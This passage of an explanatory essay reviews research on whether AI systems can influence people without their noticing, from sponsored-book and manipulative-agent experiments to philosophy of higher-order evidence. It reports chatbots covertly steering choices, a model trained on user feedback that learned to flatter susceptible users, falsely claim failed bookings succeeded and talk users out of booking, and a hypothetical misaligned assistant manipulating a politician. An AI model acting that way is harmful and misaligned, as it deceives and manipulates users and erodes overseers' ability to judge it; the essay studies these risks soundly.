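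Tang and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot, but did not test whether the advertisements changed what anyone bought. Their groups were small, about 30 people each. Nearly all participants had used ChatGPT before, and some spotted the advertising because the ChatGPT they knew did not behave that way. People who had always used chatbots with advertisements would not be able to make that comparison.

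In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a Princeton team (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did measure choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others each talked to one of five AI models: DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or Claude Opus 4.5. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

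| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | about 12% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | about 10% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | at least 35% | 35.1% |
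| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

For the detection score, the researchers first asked whether people had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's score is the share of those books that really were sponsored, and people who reported no bias scored zero. (The approximate figures in the table follow from dividing the detection score by the accuracy of the people who reported a bias.)

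A low score can therefore mean that people noticed nothing or that they guessed wrong. With the persuasive model, it mostly meant that they noticed nothing, since people who did report a bias named the right books about 80% of the time. With the search page, people who reported a bias were right only 24% of the time, little better than chance. But the search page had almost no effect on what people chose, so there was little influence to notice.

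These results give firmer evidence of unnoticed influence than the writing experiments do. When the model tried to persuade, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 34.4 percentage points higher than in the chat that only showed those books first. Only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if the model swayed all of them, it must also have swayed about 12 more people in every 100, none of whom reported bias. The true number is probably much higher, because some who noticed will have resisted or would have picked the same book anyway.

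The same subtraction doesn't prove that the model that hid its intent swayed anyone without their noticing. It swayed about 14 people in a hundred, and 14.6% reported a bias, so in principle everyone it swayed could be among those who reported one. That would be a strange coincidence, but because it is possible, this condition doesn't provide the strongest proof of unnoticed influence, even though it had the lowest detection rate among the persuasive models.

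### Labels and concealment

Labels and an advance warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not a statistically significant drop. Labels may still help, because the standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report are consistent with a real drop of about 12 points, but even that would leave most of the model's influence in place. The comparison is also less reliable than one within a single experiment, because the team ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people.

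The labels stayed on screen throughout, so the two thirds of people who did not report bias probably saw them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people did not connect the labels with the way the chatbot was arguing. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion isn't "bias" and answered accordingly, in which case the detection score partly measures what people mean by the word. Either way, knowing that a book was sponsored did not stop most participants from choosing one.

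Telling the model to hide its intent reduced both detection and persuasion. Measured against the chat that only showed sponsored books first, the hidden version swayed fewer than half as many people as the open one. An operator trying to sell as many books as possible would have no reason to hide the persuasion, at least in a single session, since few people noticed the open version. Hiding it might increase sales over time if customers who noticed persuasion stopped using the chatbot, but the experiment was too short to test this.

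The models' methods of persuasion partly explain this. They described sponsored books at length, with superlatives and remarks tailored to the customer, and gave the other books flat descriptions or added caveats. They rarely made things up. The flat descriptions and caveats predicted people's choices better than any form of praise did, but this is only a correlation, because each model chose its own techniques during the conversation. When told to hide their intent, the models described the other books much more fairly, which seems to account for much of the lost influence.

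A customer can recognise gushing praise of one book, but a flat description of another is hard to object to because she cannot see the better description the model could have written. To notice what was missing, she would have to know the book already or look it up, and the researchers had asked participants not to search the web.

After choosing, people could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Persuaded customers kept their books about as often as everyone else, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created "genuine conviction". But between 61% and 70% of people in every group took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most participants cared very little which book they had chosen. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer a choice of this kind, and people may well be harder to steer when they are spending their own money on something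 they need.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. Roughly one in seven people who had wanted their book changed their minds. The rest either liked the book regardless or did not mind how they had come to choose it.

### Agents with hidden objectives

The sponsored products in the book experiment were chosen at random, so a persuaded customer was not necessarily worse off. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could lead people to choices that were bad for them. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about either money or emotions. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a quarrel. People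 rated the options, talked to an AI agent, and rated them again.

One agent tried to help. A second secretly aimed to steer the person toward a harmful option. A third had the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the second and 41.5% with the third. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative agents. The figure for the helpful agent in those scenarios is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results, and the difference from the manipulative agents is large either way. Even with the helpful agent, people moved to a harmful financial option surprisingly often, which suggests that they found the financial problems confusing or did not hold firm views about them.

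Sabour and colleagues argue that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, because most of them called the manipulative agents helpful. This is weak evidence, since people can find an agent helpful and still suspect it of having a hidden motive. Better evidence comes from the comments people wrote without being asked about hidden motives. In the financial scenarios, nobody who had talked to the helpful agent mentioned suspecting one, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only a hidden objective and 28.9% for the one that also had tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figure was below 10% for both manipulative agents. These are minimum figures, because some people may have been suspicious without mentioning it.

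The psychological tactics seem to have made the agent easier to spot without leading more people to switch to a harmful option, although they had a somewhat larger effect on how people rated the financial options. An AI built to manipulate may therefore need only an instruction and a friendly manner, and special techniques could expose it. But each group had so few people that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate added effect from the tactics.

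The researchers used imaginary problems for all of these decisions to avoid harming anyone, and they excluded people with conditions that made them vulnerable. The results therefore leave it uncertain how people would behave if their own money or relationships were at risk, and they provide no evidence about the people most likely to be hurt.

### Learning a bias from an AI

In all these studies, somebody had told a language model what to favour. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people could also pick up a bias from AI that nobody had intentionally built in. They briefly showed 50 people sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image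 classifier (a convolutional neural network) on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. Because people's answers were inconsistent, leaning toward "sad" helped the network predict them.

A new group first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, each time they judged a set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. The researchers were interested in the first answer, which people gave before seeing the network's. These first answers became steadily more biased as people learned to judge faces the way the network did, and by the last session with the network, 61% of them were "more sad". When people saw other people's answers instead, no such increase occurred.

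Unlike opinions about social media, judgments of these faces can be checked against a correct average, which the researchers set when they made the images. A shift toward "sad" is therefore a mistake and cannot be a reasonable change of mind. But the participants weren't foolish to be influenced, because, as Glickman and Sharot point out, someone who believes that an AI is better at a task has good reason to learn from it. People who worked with an accurate AI did improve.

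Across experiments with 1,401 people in total, Glickman and Sharot report that participants were often unaware of how much the AI influenced them, and that this made them more susceptible to it. The participants knew the AI was there and saw each of its answers. Not knowing the extent of the influence is a milder error than believing oneself unaffected, but it could matter just as much to someone deciding how far to trust her own judgement after months of using an AI.

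In experiments by the psychologists Vicente and Matute, people classified images of tissue samples with help from an AI that made a consistent error. When the AI's recommendations stopped, people kept making the same error. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes a later experiment with a similar design. People saw fifteen samples of the kind that the AI got wrong, ten with its advice and then five without. Their errors on the last five measured how much of the bias they had kept. These studies mainly measured mistakes rather than awareness, so they are better evidence that AI influence can persist after the advice stops than that people fail to notice it.

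In the later study, warning people that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they acquired. The writing experiments found no such benefit. One plausible explanation is that someone classifying tissue can respond to a warning by looking more carefully at the image, which contains the correct answer, while someone writing about the death penalty has nothing comparable to check. If that is right, warnings should help most when people have independent evidence and least when they are forming an opinion. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of study also differed in their warnings, participants and AI systems, and nobody has compared them directly.

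### How long the effects lasted, and what was at stake

| Study | AI system | What people missed | How researchers measured noticing | Effect followed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | GPT-3 | Slant, effect | Agreement with two statements | Minutes |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Slant, effect | Agreement with similar statements | Short term only |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Purpose | Ratings and open questions | No choices measured |
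| Salvi and colleagues | Five models from 2025 or so | Slant | Question about bias, then naming books | One session |
| Sabour and colleagues | Chat agents with hidden objectives | Purpose | Unprompted comments | One session |
| Glickman and Sharot | Image classifier | Size of the effect | People's own sense of the influence | 300 trials |

None of these experiments followed the influence for long. In the second autocomplete experiment, people gave their first opinion several weeks before writing, but their final one shortly afterward. Dolan notes that the shift might fade over the following weeks, or might build up if people used a biased assistant every day. Salvi and colleagues make a similar point about shopping, where repeated use could make people either more trusting or more suspicious.

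Small shifts in opinion could still matter if they affected enough people. Naaman told Science News that changing the votes of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. For an autocomplete tool to do that, the shift would have to last until polling day, survive opposing arguments, and change how people voted. The experiments tested none of these conditions. Participants wrote about serious subjects such as the death penalty, but their answers had no consequences.

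The other studies also tested decisions with low or imaginary stakes. A chatbot can steer a reader toward a book that she would swap for a dollar, and an agent can talk someone into a bad decision in an imaginary situation. Nobody has shown an AI secretly controlling, over months, a decision that people care about and have time to think over. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically, so its absence is not evidence that this kind of control is impossible.

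The experiments support a modest version of the first step in the argument about safeguards, that AI systems can change what people think and choose, and that many people don't notice. The later steps need further evidence because they concern people who are judging the AI itself. Researchers could test those steps by having people whose job is to evaluate an AI system work with a biased assistant for some time, then checking whether they had become worse at spotting that bias. None of these studies did so.

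## How strong could AI influence become, and does anyone have to intend it?

Evidence that AI is very persuasive does not necessarily show that its influence goes undetected, because influence can be strong without being hidden. In the book-shopping experiment, open persuasion worked better than hidden persuasion.

Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A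 control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift they caused | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the proposals a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
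| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They also chose the proposals, and everyone except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000. During coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group that human belonged to.

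In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and fundraisers from a British canvassing firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the models wrote about as briefly and slowly as a debater. The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points in either direction.

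Slowing the models also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. This is a correlation. The slow version also changed both speed and length, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why groups that made more claims were more persuasive. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or it might look like a stronger case.

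Either way, people could see the claims the AI was making. They rated the full-speed AI's arguments as stronger than the slowed version's and said they had learned more from it. Someone who said she changed her mind because she had heard a lot of new facts could well have been right. The researchers did not ask people what had changed their minds, so the experiments show strong influence but do not show that anyone failed to notice it.

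However, people mostly failed to notice which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. A person could therefore know that the facts had persuaded her without knowing that some of them were invented. The AI's speed may have made this worse, since long messages in quick succession leave little time to think of objections. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

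### Influence that nobody intended

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, but a system could also come to influence people because of how its developer trained it. Developers often have people rate a chatbot's answers, or use a second model to predict such ratings, and then train the chatbot to give more of the answers that score well. They mostly use paid raters, but they can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users.

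Suppose a student shows a chatbot two essays in turn and gives each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If it lists an essay's faults, she approves 50% of the time. If it praises the first essay, she approves 70% of the time. Training on her ratings will then favour praise even when the essay doesn't deserve it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. But the praise may also persuade her that her writing needs no correction, and she might then approve of praise for her second essay 80% of the time. Over the two essays, criticism gets an average of $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$ thumbs-up and praise gets $0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5$. The change in the student accounts for 0.1 of that 1.5, because her approval of praise rose from 70% to 80%.

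More generally, write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for what the student believes and wants when she reads each reply, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the replies, and $A$ for the chance that she approves. The total that training tries to increase is

$$R = A(u_1, x_1) + A(u_2, x_2), \quad \text{where } u_2 \text{ depends on } u_1 \text{ and } x_1.$$

Training can increase $R$ by finding replies that suit the student as she is, or by finding a first reply that makes her easier to please. The formula does not distinguish between the two. The developer wanted satisfied users, and the explanation does not require the chatbot to have anything resembling an intention. If training counted only the rating of the first reply, it would not reward changing the student, although the flattery it did reward could still change her.

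Suppose most users dislike flattery and mark it down, as a developer might hope, and only two in a hundred respond well to it.

| The chatbot's behaviour | Approval from the 98 | Approval from the 2 | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 60% | 40% | 59.6% |
| Flatters everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Flatters only the 2 | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |

Among 100 users, flattering only the two who are susceptible gives the best average score. If the chatbot can recognise those two from what they write, training will push it to flatter only them, and the other 98 will never see the flattery.

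In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this pattern by taking Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and training it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the model learned to encourage them because some gave better ratings when it did. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, it learned to pick them out and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

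In another setting, the assistant tried to book something for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York. A user with a non-existent ticket will find out by the time they reach the airport, but one who was persuaded to stay at home may never suspect anything. Nobody had asked for this subtler form of influence, but training favoured it because the filter didn't catch it.

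The researchers also let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is poor evidence for or against intent.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. They admit that one setting was unrealistic, because users who followed harmful advice went on to have a good experience and rated the assistant more highly. Their attempts to train over as many as ten exchanges were also too unstable to reveal any extra manipulation, so the slow change in the student remains largely hypothetical. However, they argue that even a small minority of real users rewarding bad advice would be enough to cause the problem. They also cite a study with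 human raters in which training taught models to win approval for wrong answers.

### What real users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in real conversations. The team came mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the University of Toronto. They used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and did not read the conversations themselves.

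Sharma and colleagues describe a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. Even if no one intended it, an AI might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her without her realising to rank economic needs above the environment, or write a public comment for her that misrepresents what she thinks.

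Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they graded from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the AI confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment was rarer. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

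They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message written by the AI and then regretting it. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that there were none. The method detects only harm that shows up in the same conversation, and a person whose values had shifted without her noticing would have no reason to mention it.

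Claude rarely made things up in these conversations. More often it emphatically agreed with users' existing suspicions, for example that relatives or the authorities were watching them. Users usually asked for this agreement and then built on it. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how many would have held the same beliefs without Claude.

The researchers studied users' ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower where people's value judgements or actions appeared distorted. This fits the idea that users penalise influence only if they notice and regret it. But the researchers had partly relied on expressions of regret to identify distorted judgements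 and actions, so low ratings would be expected in those cases.

Training directly on these ratings would reward disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts human ratings during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the model choose among them. The model, by contrast, chose disempowering answers about as often as they occurred among the candidates. This suggests that using it in training would do little to encourage or prevent such answers.

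Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the classifying, so one Claude model was judging conversations with other Claude models. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If Claude Opus 4.5 shared a blind spot with the models it was judging, the rates could be too low.

### Are there adversarial examples for people?

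Dai was worried about systems that could search for weaknesses in human judgement much more thoroughly than any chatbot does now. In the discussion of his 2018 posts, he explained that he had once thought people's mistakes were like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning made him suspect that such mistakes were far more common. If so, a system would not have to search far to find a wrong but very convincing argument.

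The critic who had expected explicit reasoning to catch such failures also pointed out that human reasoning works well in environments very unlike those in which people evolved, while image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He added that either one can make people so confident that they ignore the other. He suggested that cults and conspiracy theories might be examples of people exploiting these weaknesses without AI.

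Another participant thought the idea led to a dilemma. If people can never identify the situations in which their values fail, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can, they are safe. This overlooks other possibilities, such as people recognising a failure too late, or only when somebody else points it out.

Experiments on vision provide some indirect evidence. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes how researchers made small changes to images that caused neural networks to misclassify them, then briefly showed the images to people. Most people made more mistakes than with the original images. The researchers also tested images with the pattern of changes flipped, which kept the amount of visual noise the same but broke the match between pattern and picture. The comparison suggested that the match contributed to the mistakes. *Investigating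 Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the loss of accuracy at about 10% when images were shown for 60 to 70 milliseconds. One explanation is that people had no time for the slower processing that would normally correct a first impression. That would support Dai's critic, at least for people who have time to think.

Later work found stronger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, 2023) used networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Small image changes found with these networks strongly altered what people saw and could steer them toward a category chosen in advance, while changes of a similar size found with ordinary networks left people's perception stable. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports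 that people were influenced by image changes that an observer might dismiss as a harmless flaw.

One of Kokotajlo's reasons for thinking that irresistible inputs would work only on AIs was that an attacker can copy an AI and experiment on the copy. These results weaken that reason. The researchers couldn't copy their participants, but they could search for weaknesses in a network that resembled human vision closely enough, and then test what they found on people.

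However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people only weakly agreed with neural networks about what adversarial images showed, and that agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and the answers people could pick from. Agreeing with a network's label is a different test from being steered by an altered photograph, so this does not refute Gaziv. But it shows that an experiment's design can easily make human and machine perception look more alike than they are.

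Misidentifying an object is also very different from accepting a bad argument. An attacker looking for irresistible arguments would need a good model of how people reason about values. A language model might one day predict people's reactions accurately enough to serve that purpose, but these experiments don't show that irresistible arguments exist.

### The case for extreme persuasion

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay posted online in early 2026, argues that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could persuade people without irresistible arguments. In its example, a busy politician's AI assistant is trying to make her distrust a longtime adviser. The assistant tells her that the adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately. A think tank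 publishes a report that makes his past advice look bad, and angry emails arrive from voters. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, the assistant shows her the weakest counterarguments it can find. Much of this material comes from the same AI, but to her it looks like independent confirmation. The assistant has also been right many times before, including once when she ignored it and suffered serious consequences.

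In this story, the AI's power comes from the politician's trust and from its control over what she sees. The author thinks an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, and that they would have no particular reason to be suspicious of that one piece of advice, but doesn't expect it to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. People who stopped to check everything would work more slowly and lose out to those who trusted their AI.

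The essay makes strong assumptions. Its AI is better than humans at every job that can be done remotely, and it is deliberately trying to spread particular falsehoods. Different AIs may cooperate in the deception, and nobody has taken precautions. The author suggests precautions such as giving AIs with conflicting goals the chance to expose one another, and preventing copies of the same AI from coordinating through a large shared memory.

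Even in the story, the deception could be detected. The politician could have spoken to the adviser herself, or asked someone who did not rely on the AI to trace where the think tank got its data. The story's point is that she would never think to do either. That would be enough to leave her deceived, but it doesn't show that nobody could have found out.

A critic commenting on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compared AIs to human technical advisers, who often have their own aims and may exaggerate the dangers in their field. The critic said these advisers have considerable influence, but would not call them extremely persuasive, and noted that democracies have survived them. The author replied that a human adviser can't influence many other decision-makers at once, and that politicians still do most of their own thinking about whether the advice is true. The author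 added that an AI that summarises their documents and conversations would take over much of that thinking. The critic accepted that people would be tempted to defer to such a capable AI on every question of strategy, but thought it odd to call this persuasion.

The critic is probably right about the word, but the distinction matters more for measurement than for safety. An experiment in which people argue with an unfamiliar AI for 15 minutes tests how well the AI argues. It reveals little about how far people would follow an assistant that had given them good advice for a year.

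Other sceptics doubt that AI will soon become much more persuasive than people. One argument is that evolution has already made people good at persuasion, though not at mathematics, because persuading others has long mattered for survival and reproduction. The draw between the slowed models and the coached debaters fits this view, but outside an experiment nobody has to slow the models down. Another argument is that people and institutions adapt when someone keeps exploiting them, whereas software doesn't adapt by itself. Those who believe extreme persuasion is possible answer that cult leaders and dictators have succeeded anyway.

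The sceptics' strongest evidence is that the effects fade quickly. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy proposals re-rated the proposals. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. People who had only been trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to still show the AI's effect on their opinions months later. Each participant gave only one later rating, so it is unclear whether most of the loss came within days or over several months.

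Hackenburg and colleagues add that it would be hard to hold people's attention for 14 minutes without paying them. In mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches may matter more than how convincing it is. These are good reasons to doubt that a single chatbot conversation will transform anyone's politics. They are less reassuring about someone who consults the same assistant every working day, because nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

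## Can a person show that they are not being influenced?

Someone who consults the same assistant every working day may want to check whether it has changed her judgement. The easiest check is to ask herself. Her answer has some value, since in most of the experiments a minority did notice something. Step 2 of the argument about safeguards, that her answer is worthless because people would feel uninfluenced whether or not they were, is therefore a little too strong. But her answer is worth little when an influence is hard to feel, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

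Suppose the assistant has influenced 10% of the people in her position on some question. Suppose also that 95% of the influenced people and 98% of the uninfluenced ones feel free of influence. If $I$ again stands for "she was influenced" and $F$ for "she feels uninfluenced", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(I \mid F) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.977} \approx 9.7\%.$$

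Out of 1,000 such people, 977 feel free of influence, of whom 95 were influenced and 882 were not. She knows she is one of these 977, which lowers the chance that the assistant influenced her from 10% to about 9.7%.

An outside test could do much better than introspection. Suppose 20% of influenced people and 90% of uninfluenced people pass it. Then 20 of the 100 influenced people and 810 of the 900 uninfluenced people will pass, and passing lowers the chance that a person is influenced from 10% to about 2.4%. The test still misses a fifth of influenced people, and someone who fails is slightly more likely than not to be uninfluenced. It works better than introspection only because the two groups' pass rates are so different.

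She can't close this gap in evidence by searching her thoughts more often. If the searches were independent of each other, about 48 of them would provide as much evidence as passing the test once. But whatever kept her from feeling the influence the first time will probably do so again.

A feeling of having been influenced would be more informative. Only 5 influenced and 18 uninfluenced people in the thousand have it, so it raises the chance that a person has been influenced to about 22%. With these numbers, suspicion is usually mistaken but still a good reason to look further.

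The book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives some real figures. About 78% of the people whose chatbot tried to persuade them reported no bias, compared with about 90% of those whose chatbot only showed them sponsored books first. A reader who thought she had a 10% chance of talking to the persuasive version, and noticed no bias, should have lowered that chance to just under 9%. (This is the chance that the chatbot tried to persuade her, which is different from the chance that it succeeded.)

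### Evidence about one's own thinking

To use figures like these, a person has to regard herself as one case among a thousand, which is hard when her own reasoning seems good to her. Pilots have the same difficulty at high altitude, where lack of oxygen (hypoxia) impairs their reasoning and can leave them more relaxed and confident than usual. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. Elga argues that she should become much less confident in her calculation, even if she is unaffected and has made no mistake.

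Her altitude is higher-order evidence because it affects how well she can work out whether she has enough fuel, not how much is in the tank. Someone on the ground with the same instrument readings could do the same calculation and trust the result.

Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes an imaginary drug that leaves people feeling normal but ruins the ability of about 80% of them to solve logic puzzles. Those affected almost always get the answers wrong but defend them with extreme confidence. A volunteer drinks a cup of coffee and then tries a practice question about what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

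The answer is correct, and the volunteer may well be one of the immune 20%, but Christensen still thinks the volunteer's confidence should drop sharply. Would it be reasonable to bet heavily on the answer? If the answer were the dose of a medicine for a critically ill patient, would it be acceptable to prescribe it without asking anyone else to check?

The volunteer cannot show that he is immune by arguing that his answer is plainly right and that susceptible people almost always get wrong answers. To establish that his answer is correct, he would have to rely on the ability that the drug may have ruined. The arithmetic behind the argument is sound. If 2% of susceptible people and all immune people solved the puzzle, a correct answer would raise his chance of being immune from 20% to about 93%. A friend who had not touched the coffee could solve the puzzle herself and use this calculation.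 Christensen imagines videos of earlier volunteers who use the same argument to defend absurd answers.

People could easily mistake having good reasons for proof that an AI system has not influenced them. Suppose a woman reads that her assistant tends to make its users overrate it. She reviews her reasons for rating it highly, finds them good, and concludes that it has not affected her. Her reasons may be good, but she would probably have found them good even if it had affected her.

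### Must the check be independent?

Many philosophers accept some form of independence requirement. Under such a requirement, a person who has evidence that some of her thinking is unreliable must judge its reliability without using that thinking. She may use everything else she knows, including how often people in her situation make mistakes.

Oddly, if the pilot calculated correctly, she has to disregard good evidence to satisfy the requirement. Her instrument readings have not changed, and they still show that she has enough fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* also describes an objection by Thomas Kelly, who thinks the requirement would make it too easy to be rational. A pilot could miscalculate, become suitably less confident when she noticed her altitude, and count as rational despite her earlier mistake. Christensen replies that a pilot who got every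 step right has still reasoned better than one who did not.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), argues that the correct rules for forming beliefs would conflict. One would require the pilot to believe what her evidence supports, and another would require her to suspend judgement. Adding an exception for self-doubt leads to the same problem, because she could also get evidence that she applies the exception badly. This would go on forever unless some rule applied regardless of such doubts. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that if philosophers accept such a rule, they have no good reason to let self-doubt overturn the pilot's original belief.

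On this view, the pilot can remain confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that belief. Sophie Horowitz objects that this would let the pilot build up an impressive record. She could do a series of calculations, count each as correct because she believes the answer, and conclude that hypoxia had never affected her. Someone who used AI-influenced judgement to decide how often an AI had been right could build up a record for the AI in the same way.

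Other opponents of the requirement think that if the pilot's calculation was correct, she should keep her belief and also dismiss the worry about hypoxia. This avoids the strange combination of beliefs, but dismissing the worry looks dogmatic, and most people would consider it unsafe.

Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware* accepts that the rules conflict and that whatever the pilot believes will be imperfect in some way, but holds that losing confidence is the better option. Christensen also has trouble saying exactly what the pilot must set aside. She can't set aside every fact about her reasoning, because some of them matter, such as whether the calculation was complicated. His paper *Formulating Independence* addresses this problem, and in *Disagreement*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he admitted that he wasn't happy with any version of the requirement he had.

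Part of this dispute concerns what a perfect reasoner should believe. If someone never makes mistakes, any evidence that she has made one is misleading, and respecting it will make her beliefs less accurate. But someone worried about AI influence does not know whether her reasoning is sound. A rule to trust it whenever it is sound would not help her, because her reasoning will seem sound either way. She can instead follow a rule to check it some other way, although nobody has yet stated such a rule precisely.

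### Influences that have nothing to do with the truth

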